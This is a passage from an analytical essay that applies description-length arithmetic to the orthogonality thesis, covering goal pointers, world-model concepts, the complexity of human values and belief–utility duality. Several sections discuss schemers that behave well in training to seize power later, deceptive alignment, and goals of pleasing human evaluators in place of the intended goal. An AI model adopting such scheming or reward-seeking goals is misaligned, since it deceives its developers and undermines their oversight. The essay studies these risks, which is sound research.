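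The derivation is easy because it assumes the only disputed claim, that one program can pursue any goal in the class. Without such a program, the derivation does not establish the bound. The constant also has to be the same for every goal. If each goal had its own constant, the bound would always hold, because the constant could be made large enough to cover any amount of extra code.

The assumption holds for agents with unlimited computing power, because the expected-utility formula in the previous section is a short program that takes the utility function as input. Nobody has produced a comparable program that runs on real computers and pursues every tractable goal well.

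### What the optimizer and the goal share

The equality reading is the stronger claim that the agent's shortest program is about as long as the sum. Whether this is true depends on how much the optimizer and the goal have in common.

K(G|O*) is the length of the shortest program for G when the computer already has O*, the shortest program for O. The chain rule for description length is

K(O,G) = K(O) + K(G|O*) + O(1)

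where K(O,G) is the length of the shortest program that prints both, and O(1) stands for an error no larger than some fixed constant. (This O has nothing to do with the optimizer.) Half of the rule is obvious, since one way to describe the pair is to describe O and then describe G with O's help. The other half, that no method does much better, has what Grünwald and Vitányi call a difficult proof.

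The rule uses O* rather than O because O* contains slightly more information. Running O* produces O, and counting the bits of O* gives K(O), which in general can't be computed from O alone. *The Informational Cost of Structure* (2026) explains that this extra information keeps the error down to a constant. If the rule used O instead, the error could grow with the logarithm of the lengths involved, which is about 20 bits for programs of a million bits.

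The mutual information between the optimizer and the goal is the number of bits that having O* saves when describing G:

I(O:G) = K(G) − K(G|O*)

Substituting this into the chain rule gives

K(O,G) = K(O) + K(G) − I(O:G) + O(1)

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes mutual information as the number of bits two descriptions can share when given together. It is symmetric, so knowing the goal shortens the description of the optimizer by as many bits as knowing the optimizer shortens the description of the goal. Apart from a constant, it is never negative, because extra information that isn't counted in a description's length never makes the description longer.

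Shared content therefore makes the joint description of an optimizer and its goals shorter than the sum of their separate descriptions. This contradicts the equality reading but is consistent with the upper bound. Yudkowsky's phrase "no extra difficulty" fits the upper bound better, because it rules out added difficulty but allows reduced difficulty. A critic who shows that some goals take unusually little extra description for a given optimizer has refuted Taylor's equation, but not the upper bound.

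The discount matters to a forecaster because it makes some combinations of intelligence and goal simpler than others. But an optimizer cannot share more bits with a goal than it contains, so the discount, I(O:G), is never much more than K(O), which is a constant for any one optimizer. If the constant in the equation may depend on the optimizer, the equation is true for every goal and therefore uninformative. It is informative only if the constant is small and the same for all optimizers.

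A goal and an optimizer rarely share much information by chance. Grünwald and Vitányi show that random processing raises the information one string contains about another by d bits with a probability of order 2^−d. A random process without access to the optimizer would therefore produce a goal that shares 20 bits with it about once in a million tries, give or take a constant factor. But real goals and optimizers have common causes, such as the world they both describe or the training that produced them. The next section covers how much information they share as a result.

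### An example in bits

Suppose the shortest program for an optimizer is 10,000 bits long. This example ignores small constants and assumes for now that the shortest program for an agent consists of the optimizer and the goal.

The first goal is to maximize paperclips. Describing it from scratch takes 600 bits, of which 550 define a paperclip and 50 give the instruction to make as many as possible. The optimizer already contains a catalogue of objects that includes paperclips, and pointing to that entry takes 20 bits. Given the optimizer, describing the goal takes 20 + 50 = 70 bits, so the goal and the optimizer share 600 − 70 = 530 bits.

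The second goal is to make as many copies as possible of a pattern chosen by coin tosses. It also takes 600 bits to describe, but nothing in the optimizer shortens the description.

The third goal takes 600 bits and shares nothing with the optimizer either. An agent with this goal gives it up on reflection unless its designers add a 400-bit patch that keeps the agent from examining the goal.

| Goal | Optimizer plus goal | Bits shared | Extra machinery | Shortest agent |
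|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10,600 | 530 | 0 | 10,070 |
| Copies of a random pattern | 10,600 | 0 | 0 | 10,600 |
| Goal that needs a patch | 10,600 | 0 | 400 | 11,000 |

The equality reading gets the random pattern right and overestimates the paperclip agent by 530 bits. Only the third goal breaks the upper bound.

In the third case, if the same patch worked for every goal, designers could add it to the optimizer. The optimizer would then take 10,400 bits, and the bound would hold again. To refute the strong form, a critic has to find machinery that only some goals need. Yudkowsky's imaginary defect of self-examination would qualify if only some goals needed it, but description length would not reflect most of the harm, because an agent can become much worse at thinking without its program getting much longer.

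### Agents with no general optimizer inside

The chain rule applies to the pair of optimizer and goal, while the equation is about the finished agent. The pair is always enough to build the agent, but it can't always be recovered from the agent's behaviour. When it can't, a program that specifies neither the optimizer nor the goal may produce the same behaviour in fewer bits.

Suppose the goal is never to lose at noughts and crosses against opponents who only make legal moves. A general optimizer given this goal would play perfectly, but so would a short list of rules, and extra intelligence would not improve on it. If the list takes 500 bits, the shortest agent for this goal takes about 500 bits, while the optimizer and goal together take over 10,000. Their sum is still an upper bound on the length of the shortest agent, but it is more than 20 times the actual length.

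This affects any goal that is narrow enough to achieve by a fixed routine. It affects the goal of maximizing paperclips in the real world much less, because that could involve mining, negotiation, physics and anything else that helps. A defender of the equation can also exclude the list of rules by requiring the agent to be generally intelligent. Taylor's version does this, since it concerns agents with "a given level of intelligence". But this requires a definition of a level of intelligence that doesn't refer to any particular goal.

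### Holding intelligence fixed

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

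In this definition the goal belongs to the environment, which determines what earns a reward. This suits an optimizer with a blank for its goal, because one can fill the blank with "collect the reward" and compute the score. But a finished paperclip maximizer would ignore any reward that did not lead to more paperclips, so it could score very badly even if it planned superbly. One way around this is to score the optimizer first, then count a finished agent as equally intelligent if it advances its own goal as well as the optimizer would with that goal in the blank. This resembles Yudkowsky's comparison between an agent that wants paperclips and one that works for pay.

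The score also depends on the programming language, and this is a more serious problem for the score than for K. Changing the language changes each K(μ) by at most a constant number of bits, but because K(μ) appears in an exponent, that constant can multiply an environment's weight enormously. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of universal computer. They choose one that gives most of the weight to environments in which any departure from that behaviour permanently ends all reward. Similar constructions make an agent that is optimal under one choice score close to the minimum under another.

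The length of "the shortest optimizer at this level of intelligence" is therefore undefined until someone decides which environments count and how much weight each one gets. In practice, a forecaster would choose environments that resemble the real world. That choice is reasonable, but it is a substantive assumption about what intelligence is for, and a different one could change which optimizer is shortest.

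### Running time

A program's running time has no effect on its description length. A short program that needs longer than the age of the universe to choose its first action counts as simpler than a slightly longer one that takes a second. The upper bound holds for the unbounded agents in the previous section, but it does not show whether anyone could build a working paperclip maximizer.

The strong form is explicitly about efficiency, so it needs a measure that includes time. Leonid Levin defined one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

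Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes, so every doubling of the running time adds one bit. Suppose one program is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^300 steps, while another is 1,100 bits long and takes 2^40 steps. The first is simpler by length alone. Levin's measure adds 300 bits to the first and 40 to the second, for totals of 1,300 and 1,140, so the second is simpler by that measure.

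Because this measure uses the logarithm of computing time, even large differences in computing time change it little. A paperclip maximizer that needed a thousand times the computing power of its rivals would add only ten bits, although hardly anyone would build it, as noted in the first section. Predicting what companies will build requires a measure that counts computing time at something closer to its price.

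Adding time also means that the total no longer splits into a part for the optimizer and a part for the goal. The time an agent takes depends on both together, because some goals lead to harder searches than others. More generally, Grünwald and Vitányi note that practical versions of K, which limit time or memory, lack some of the elegant properties of the original. The symmetry of mutual information is probably one of the properties lost. Given two large prime numbers, a computer can multiply them almost instantly. Given only the product, a program of fixed length can find the primes by trying every possibility, so without a time limit each determines the other with almost no extra bits. With a time limit, the product is still quick to compute from the primes, but there is no known way for an ordinary computer to get the primes from the product quickly. An optimizer might likewise contain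 everything needed to describe a goal, in a form that would take far too long to extract.

The strong form could therefore hold for description length but not for running time. A single program with a blank for the goal might accept every goal and still run much faster for some goals than for others that are equally tractable. A later section covers the drawbacks of keeping the goal replaceable in actual designs.

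### Is "good" a smaller target than "smart"?

Description length also supports a well-known argument for pessimism about AI. The core of intelligence seems simple: search through the available actions and take the one that leads to the most of something. Human values seem complicated, with overlapping and conflicting drives that nobody has managed to write down in a few pages. An agent that is both smart and good needs the complicated part as well as the simple part, so it should be much harder to find than one that is merely smart.

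The second premise comes from Arbital's *Complexity of value*, which holds that the things people want AIs to want are "complicated in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense", and that an AI with a simple goal written directly into it would not behave acceptably. The orthogonality thesis does not imply this premise, because an AI could be free to have any goal even if human values had a short description.

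The step from complexity to difficulty relies on a probability distribution. If coin tosses supply the input to a universal computer, the chance that they produce a particular program of length n is 2^−n. This suggests giving each object x the weight 2^−K(x). Grünwald and Vitányi call this weighting a rigorous form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

The same weighting shows what is at stake in the equality reading. If an agent's length is the sum of two lengths, its weight is the product of two weights:

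2^(−K(O) − K(G)) = 2^(−K(O)) × 2^(−K(G))

The optimizer and goals are then statistically independent, so under this distribution, learning how an agent thinks would not help a forecaster predict what it wants. Simple goals would still be more likely than complicated ones. Content shared between the optimizer and goals multiplies the agent's weight by 2^I(O:G). In the earlier example, paperclips and the random pattern each take 600 bits to describe on their own. The 530 bits that paperclips share with the optimizer make the paperclip agent 2^530 times as likely as the random-pattern agent, a number with 160 digits.

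Three points weaken the pessimistic argument even if one accepts the distribution. The argument compares one complicated goal with simple alternatives, but many slightly different sets of values might be good enough, and their weights add up. Human values could also be described indirectly. "Find out what these people want and do that" is a short description if the agent can observe the people, and *Complexity of value* allows for this because it rules out only solutions that are both simple and "non-meta". Finally, the relevant length for a very capable agent is the number of bits needed to specify human values given everything the agent already contains, which may be far fewer than it would take to specify them from scratch.

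The first premise has a weakness too. Intelligence is simple if one counts a formula that no computer could run, but intelligence that works in reasonable time may be complicated. Human brains are among the most intricate objects known, and language models needed billions of parameters before they seemed at all intelligent. Nobody knows whether an optimizer that runs in reasonable time would take more bits to describe than the values.

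The more serious objection is that developers train AI systems rather than generating programs by coin toss. They start with a neural network of fixed size and repeatedly adjust its parameters to improve its performance on the training data. The network takes up the same amount of storage whether its goals end up simple or complicated. One could instead imagine rewriting the algorithm it has learned as a program in a language such as Python, and measuring the length of that program. Training may favour simplicity in some such sense, but the argument works only if training favours short programs about as strongly as 2^−K does, and nobody has shown that it does.

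Training also supplies information that coin tosses do not. A thousand pages describing human values would take up a few megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model, so length alone would not keep a model from containing them. A pessimist can still reasonably object that the training data has to single out those values from all the other goals that would produce the same behaviour during training. Whether it does depends on what the data rewards and how networks generalize from it, and description length alone does not determine either.

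## Goals that reuse what the agent already knows

An agent that understands the world already has many of the ideas that a goal might involve. Taylor therefore expects an agent's values to share information with its mental architecture, as the paperclip goal did with the optimizer's catalogue of objects. Her example is an agent that builds abstract algebraic structures (sets of objects with operations that obey fixed rules) and then looks for things in the world that behave the same way. Values stated in terms of such structures would take less extra code in this agent than in one that thinks differently. This makes some combinations of intelligence and values more natural than others, which Taylor takes to contradict the strong form.

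By the chain rule in the previous section, the equality reading fails under this kind of sharing, but the upper bound still holds. A forecaster also needs to know how large the saving is and which goals benefit from it.

### Pointing at a concept

To use invented numbers, suppose an agent's world model contains 2^20 concepts (about a million), and one of them is "healthy coral reef". Defining a healthy coral reef from scratch takes 10,000 bits, because the definition has to cover living things, seawater, disease and much else. But 20 bits are enough to give each concept its own number. The goal of having as many healthy coral reefs as possible can therefore consist of a 20-bit number and a short instruction to maximize whatever the number refers to. The instruction is the same for every goal of this kind, so this example ignores its length.

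Programmers call such a number a pointer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) applies the idea to AI, describing a trained system whose objective comes to "point to" information already in its model of the world.

A goal can also combine several concepts. The goal of maximizing healthy coral reefs where local people can fish without harming rare species might need five pointers. These take 5 × 20 = 100 bits, plus a few more bits to specify how the concepts fit together. The agent's program still contains the long definition of a reef, because the agent needs it to make predictions about reefs, so the goal doesn't have to repeat it.

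The general rule appears as a lemma in *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, a paper about a sorting method. Once a computer has a set, describing any member takes at most log₂ of the set's size in bits, plus a constant, because the member's position in a list of the set can serve as a pointer to it. A companion lemma shows that most pointers can't be much shorter than this. In the example, at least 31/32 of the concepts need a pointer of about 15 bits or more.

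### Larger world models need longer pointers

An agent that knows more has more concepts to choose between, so it needs longer pointers:

| Concepts in the world model | Goal that uses one concept | Goal that combines five |
|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 20 bits | 100 bits |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 30 bits | 150 bits |
| 2^50 (about a million billion) | 50 bits | 250 bits |

An agent with no concept of a coral reef or anything close to one would need the full 10,000 bits. The extra length of the goal therefore drops sharply when the agent learns the concept, then grows by only one bit each time the number of concepts it has doubles. Taylor makes the related point that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty the way human mathematicians do.

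One critic of the orthogonality thesis uses semiotics, the theory of signs, to argue that goals must grow more complex as agents become more intelligent. On this view, a goal is a symbol inside the agent, and its meaning depends on how it relates to the agent's other symbols, so it changes whenever the agent learns something relevant to its plans. The critic imagines an agent trained to find yellow cheese in a maze game. A simple version has no notion of anything outside the game. A superintelligent version would understand that the maze is part of a computer program, so its goal might become getting the cheese by creating a virtual environment that contains some.

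One reader agreed that bigger world models need longer codes on average, but replied that nobody has to describe a goal in the agent's own terms. An outside observer can describe both agents in the same vocabulary and say that the more intelligent one has a richer conception of the same goal. Another reader suggested that new knowledge might change how the goal symbol relates to other symbols without changing its meaning.

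These are good replies, and the table adds to them. A world model with a billion times as many concepts adds only 30 bits to a pointer. The increase is about the same for every goal that uses one concept, so none of those goals gains an advantage. The critic's more modest claim fares better. When a reader asked which way goals would shift as intelligence increased, the critic couldn't name a direction, but predicted that agents with similar intelligence and environments would tend towards similar goals. An AI that learns from human culture would probably have values related to that culture. This is plausible if an agent's goals tend to use the concepts it has learned.

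### Very few goals can be cheap

However much an agent knows, it can shorten the description of only a tiny fraction of all possible goals. To see why, write each goal as a string of n bits, so that there are 2^n of them, and count those that have a description shorter than n − d bits when the computer already has the optimizer:

1. A description is a program. The number of programs shorter than n − d bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−d−1), which comes to 2^(n−d) − 1.
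2. With the optimizer supplied, each program prints at most one goal.
3. At most 2^(n−d) − 1 goals therefore have a description that short.
4. Dividing by 2^n shows that they make up less than one in 2^d of all the goals.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives this proof for strings in general and notes that it still works when the computer has extra information to draw on. Here the extra information is the optimizer, and its content doesn't change the number of possible short descriptions. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026) similarly states that at most 2^(k+1) strings can have a description of k bits or fewer, whatever the extra information is. An optimizer that contained all of human knowledge would therefore be subject to the same limit as one that contained almost nothing, though different goals would have short descriptions.

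Among goals that take 10,000 bits to describe, fewer than one in a million have descriptions that can be shortened by more than 20 bits, and fewer than one in 2^9,900 can be described in under 100 bits. Almost all goals resemble the random pattern in the previous section, which shares nothing with the optimizer, so the equality reading is approximately true of them.

Most possible goals can be specified only by listing all their bits, but people usually state goals in sentences. A 20-word sentence drawn from a dictionary of 500,000 words, roughly the number in Webster's unabridged, takes at most 380 bits, because each word takes at most 19. If an agent understands the sentence as the speaker does, the goal adds at most about 380 bits to the agent's description, even if a full definition would take 10,000. The goals proposed in this debate, from paperclips to human flourishing, all have short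 statements like this. Large savings are therefore very common among the goals people discuss, even though they are extremely rare among all possible goals.

Taylor is right that the equality reading fails for the goals that matter in practice. But nearly all of those goals benefit from reusing what the agent already knows, so the benefit alone doesn't favour any particular one. A forecaster has to compare the lengths of the goals' pointers to learn anything about which goals a trained AI will have.

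### Carlsmith on simplicity

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes this comparison while asking whether training will produce schemers. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training only to gain power later for the sake of some other goal. One argument for expecting schemers is that nearly any ambitious long-term goal could motivate this strategy. If training favours simple programs, it can therefore produce a schemer with whichever of these goals is simplest, and that goal might be much simpler than the one the developers specified.

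Evan Hubinger, who has defended this argument, estimates a model's complexity by adding the complexities of its world model, its optimization procedure and its goal. Taylor finds a similar sum in the strong form. In his simplified analysis, Hubinger assumes that a schemer and an honest model differ only in their goals.

Carlsmith starts by estimating how much capacity a model could save by not representing a concept such as honesty. He considers a language model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes up about a million parameters. Leaving honesty out would save about a millionth of the model's capacity, an estimate he considers conservative.

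A schemer couldn't do without the concept of honesty, though, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it. Carlsmith thinks that turning a concept the model already has into a goal may well take extremely little. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts can pursue either one. If a model's goals work by pointing to concepts it already has, both goals amount to "go for *that*".

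Simpler concepts might still have shorter pointers. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at number 15 and *wabi-sabi* at number 125,355. Those numbers take 4 and 17 bits to write, a difference of 13 bits. But this requires some reason for the model to keep simple concepts near the top of the list, and the saving can't be large in any case. With 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits for an average one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save about 50 of the trillion parameters compared with an honest model whose goal had an average pointer.

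Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how strongly training favors simplicity. It is negligible as a share of the model's capacity. But if the probability of each goal were proportional to 2^−K, as in the coin-toss distribution of the previous section, a 50-bit advantage would make a goal about a million billion times as likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and he gives a reason why huge ratios might not matter. Suppose there were 2^100 goals that led to scheming for every one that didn't. If each step of training could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and he understands that a large training run may involve more than a million steps.

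These steps would help only if training somehow disadvantaged schemers, which by definition try to get good results. Carlsmith thinks it might, because a schemer has to check whether it is safe to rebel, and that effort could lower its performance. Overall, he thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but the difference may be quite small.

Carlsmith also points out a strange prediction of the argument from simplicity. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, a model that had learned to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. He doubts this, and finds it more plausible that concepts become easy to use as goals if they were important during training. "Threat" seems a simpler concept than "hydrogen" to most people, perhaps because threats mattered more to our ancestors.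 If AI training has a similar effect, the easiest goals for a model to adopt will include the one its developers specified, but also the reward it received for pursuing that goal.

### Do human values become cheap too?

The same reasoning supports a hopeful argument about human values. An AI that works with people has to predict what they will do, which depends partly on what they value. A good enough world model will therefore represent human values, however complicated they are. Making those values the AI's goal should then take only one or a few pointers into the model, perhaps 100 bits in total. If so, the complexity of human values is not much of an obstacle to building an AI that shares them.

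A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that AIs will represent human values. Treating people as if they were pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them, so an accurate model of people would probably represent those goals fairly explicitly. It might even represent the values that people try and fail to put into words. The commenter compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a math problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

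According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is correct, developers can select a character that the model already knows how to portray, much like setting a pointer, instead of defining good character from scratch.

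However, an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. In the expected-utility formula from earlier, P contains everything the agent knows about people, while U could measure human welfare or anything else. An AI that wanted to manipulate people would need to understand their values just as well as one that wanted to help them. The commenter who expects AIs to represent human values accepts this, and sees little reason why those representations should shape what the AI itself wants. The representations would still be useful to researchers who could read them out of the model and knew how to give an AI a goal of their choice.

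Nobody has shown that current training methods can reliably aim an AI at an intended goal. Yudkowsky, replying to Wentworth's post, doubts that machine learning can robustly aim an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if the goal has a reasonably short translation into the AI's concepts. He suspects that this is a bigger source of disagreement than the translation. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim AIs robustly either. The hopeful argument shows that few bits are needed to specify the goal, but it doesn't include a method for setting them correctly.

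Other goals also take little extra information to specify when an AI understands people. "Get high ratings from the people checking my work" uses concepts that any capable assistant will have. In another of Carlsmith's examples, the goal the developers specified is number 12,634 in the model's list of concepts, reward is number 35,364, and a few goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. Pointers to these goals take about 14, 16 and 7 bits, respectively. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows that the specified goal can have a very short pointer without having the shortest.

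A system that has learned what its training rewards can use a pointer to that knowledge instead of storing the goal separately. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this could turn out well or badly. The system could adopt the rewarded goal as its own, which they call corrigible alignment. It could also keep a different goal and pursue the rewarded one only until it no longer has to, which they call deceptive alignment. They think both kinds of system might have a shorter description than one that wrote out the rewarded goal again in full, because both reuse what the system already knows. They add that a system with the knowledge needed for corrigible alignment is likely to become deceptive if it also meets their other conditions.

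A saving changes the odds between two goals only if one of them saves more than the other. The invented numbers below show this under the coin-toss distribution:

| Goal | From scratch | Using the agent's concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | 10,000 bits | 100 bits |
| High ratings from human evaluators | 9,920 bits | 20 bits |
| Paperclips | 600 bits | 20 bits |

Reuse shortens the descriptions of human values and high ratings by 9,900 bits each. Human values remain 80 bits longer, so the odds between the two don't change. Paperclips save only 580 bits because they were already simple, so their advantage over human values shrinks from 9,400 bits to 80.

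The hopeful argument is therefore a good reply to the fear that human values are far too complicated to compete with a goal like making paperclips. But it gives no reassurance about goals that depend on the same knowledge of people, such as pleasing evaluators. These are the more likely rivals in practice, because pleasing evaluators earns reward during training and making paperclips usually doesn't. An 80-bit gap would still be enormous if training worked like coin tosses, but it hardly matters if training can easily supply 80 bits of information about which goal the developers meant. A later section describes experiments on which goals trained models acquire.

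### The agent's concept may not be ours

The calculations so far assume that one of the agent's concepts matches what people mean by, say, "happiness". Wentworth questions this in *The Pointers Problem*. He starts with latent variables, the parts of a world model that an agent infers instead of observing directly. People see patterns of light and infer trees, cars and other people's feelings. Their values depend mostly on these inferred things. Someone can want a stranger to be happy without ever meeting the stranger or learning whether they are happy, and would not be satisfied by a false belief that they were.

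But some things people infer don't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's world model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost, leaving the person's values undefined. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's head, and what "correspond" means.

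Wentworth gives an example of what could go wrong even when the thing people care about is real. An AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. The person ranks a world low when a picture shows news coverage of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds where they never made the news. The AI concludes that people mainly want to keep mass killings out of the news. This is the wrong goal, even though it may have a short description in terms of the AI's own concepts.

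He is more optimistic about concepts such as "tree". Trees follow a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and studying one tree helps predict others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern and find it useful. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the more general claim that the structure of the world leads very different minds to many of the same concepts.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if the hypothesis were false. A faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would then probably be very long, and developers would need great precision to install it. In the extreme case, the translation would be too long to fit inside the AI. The coral reef goal might take most of the original 10,000 bits instead of 20, and the same could be true of "do what I mean". Wentworth says he would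 find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable in such a world. He attributes roughly this picture to Yudkowsky and gives it a probability of about 10–20%.

Yudkowsky replies that he wouldn't be surprised to find an AI with a distinct concept of an electron, because such concepts help predict the natural world. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend partly on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something "easy to understand" when it takes them little effort. An AI that has no such thing as effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods handles them. He thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. Another commenter agrees, pointing out that people care about emotions and about control over their own futures. A robot that only wanted to minimize the amount of blue in the universe would hardly need to think about itself.

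One reader objects that an AI could study humans to learn what they find easy to understand, just as a person could study an intelligent alien. This is a good objection, because an AI that deals with people has reason to learn how they think. But the AI could predict people well in ordinary situations with a concept that only approximately matches theirs. The mismatch would matter most in situations unlike any that people have faced, where the AI would have had little chance to correct it.

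The risk also varies between concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an AI that has learned everyday concepts such as "dog" and "table" is unlikely to replace them with alien ones as it improves, because there may be no better way to sort dogs from other animals. But a superhuman AI may develop theoretical concepts that we don't have, just as modern physics describes the world in terms that the ancient Greeks didn't have. People also invent some concepts for a purpose, such as "pawn", which nobody would need without chess. It isn't obvious where "fairness" or "dignity" would fall. If they are more like "pawn" than like "dog", the structure of the world gives an AI little reason to arrive at them independently, and it would have to learn them from people.

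Current language models use human concepts well enough to hold a conversation about fairness. This is evidence that systems trained on human text acquire something close to those concepts. It is weaker evidence that minds in general would, because these models all learn from material that humans produced.

The theory behind the hypothesis is unfinished. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth describes checking his mathematics of abstraction against many ordinary physical systems. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the existing work for its poor selection of examples and for being vague about how the mathematics applies to them.

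Even if an AI shares all our everyday concepts, it may lack one that its developers need. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that training selects a character the model already knows, but objects that the training data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI. The model would therefore have no ready-made concept of a kind superintelligence and would have to extrapolate from the characters it does know. The post argues that the result would not have the mix of values humans would have if they chose how to become superintelligent themselves. A commenter replies that humans in that position would have no example to follow either. But humans would at least start from their own values, whereas the AI would start from a model of someone else's.

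## Whether beliefs and goals can be told apart in an agent

Adding the length of an optimizer to the length of a goal makes sense only if an agent has two such parts. The expected-utility formula clearly separates the agent's beliefs, P, from its goal, U. But an observer sees only the agent's choices, and many different pairs of P and U lead to exactly the same choices. Taylor uses this to argue against the strong form.

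### Trading probability for utility

Suppose an agent chooses an action a without knowing which world w it is in, and its choice has no effect on which world that is. The action leads to an outcome r(a, w). The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ_w P(w) · U(r(a, w))

Now take any property e that some worlds have, such as rain. Three steps turn this agent into one with different beliefs and different utilities:

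1. Double the weight of every world that has property e.
2. The weights now add up to Z = 1 + P(e), so divide them all by Z to get probabilities again.
3. Halve the utility of every outcome in the worlds that have property e.

In those worlds the doubling and the halving cancel, so the only lasting change to any term in the sum is the division by Z:

EU′(a) = EU(a) / Z

Z is positive and the same for every action, so the new agent ranks its actions exactly as the old one did. Any positive factor would work, not only two.

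For example, an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella:

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent's probabilities** | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| **Second agent's probabilities** | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |

Both agents take the umbrella. The second thinks rain is more likely but has less at stake if it comes, and its expected utilities are the first agent's divided by 1.25.

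Watching the two agents learn doesn't help tell their beliefs from their goals. Suppose both hear a forecast that is three times as common before rain as before dry weather. The first agent's probability of rain rises to 1/2 and the second's to 2/3. Taking the umbrella is now worth 6 to the first agent and leaving it is worth 3, while the second agent's figures are 4 and 2, so they still make the same choice.

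The third step works only if each outcome records whether e was true. Suppose that carrying an umbrella leads to the outcome "dry clothes, full hands" in any weather, with a utility of 5. The third step would have to make this outcome worth 2.5 in rain and 5 otherwise, but a utility function gives each outcome only one number. To assign both values, we would have to count "dry clothes, full hands, in rain" as a separate outcome.

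An observer can use bets to measure an agent's beliefs only if the observer already knows something about its values. For example, an observer could offer the agent a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a spinner with a 30% chance of winning comes up. If the prize is worth the same to the agent in any weather, the agent will choose the spinner if it puts rain at 25% and bet on rain if it puts rain at 40%. But the second agent in the table, which puts rain at 40%, will also choose the spinner if it values the prize half as much in rain. Its bet on rain is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of a dry-weather prize, and the spinner is worth 0.3 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.24.

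Probability and utility can be exchanged in the same way in finance. Suppose investors put the chance of a slump at 25% and value an extra pound twice as much in a slump as in a boom. They will pay the same prices as investors who value every pound equally and put the chance of a slump at 40%. Derivatives traders routinely use adjusted probabilities like these.

Abram Demski describes a more general version in *Probability is real and value is complex*, crediting the idea to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In his example, two worlds are equally likely. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a nasty swamp and the right path to a fairly nice village. Going left is better on average. Demski then mixes the probabilities and utilities in a way that preserves this preference. Under the agent's new beliefs, going left lowers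 its probability of being in the golden-city world from 50% to about 25%. A commenter objects that someone who thinks the choice of path is independent of which world they are in can't hold such beliefs. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird, but he regards axioms that forbid this kind of mixing, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, as cheating. The umbrella example is harder to dismiss because it doesn't need any such correlation.

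### What Taylor concludes from the duality

Taylor points out that nobody thinks intelligence is independent of beliefs, since more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate ones. Taylor then argues that if an observer can exchange beliefs for values without changing anything the agent does, it would be odd for intelligence to constrain only the beliefs.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than her argument that unintelligent agents are too inconsistent to have utility functions at all. A defender of the thesis could answer that evidence and reasoning change only one component of an agent's beliefs, and that the other component, such as its starting assumptions about things it can never test, can vary as freely as its goals. Taylor doubts that beliefs divide neatly into these two components. Her reasons come from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical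 statements, which the next section covers.

Taylor also points out that Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips depends on the duality between beliefs and goals. The story replaces a strange goal with a strange belief and assumes that the resulting behaviour is the same. The replacement is imperfect, because people who made paperclips for money would stop if they learned that the aliens never paid, while an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would carry on. She therefore suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future or in another universe, where nobody can check.

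The duality is a weak objection to the strong form. An observer can describe one agent in several ways, but all the descriptions predict the same actions, so a forecaster who wants to know whether a machine will turn the Earth into paperclips doesn't need to choose between them. Engineers can also still write P and U as separate parts of a program and change either one. The duality does make it harder to measure K(goals) in an agent that someone else built, or that training produced.

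### Planners and rewards

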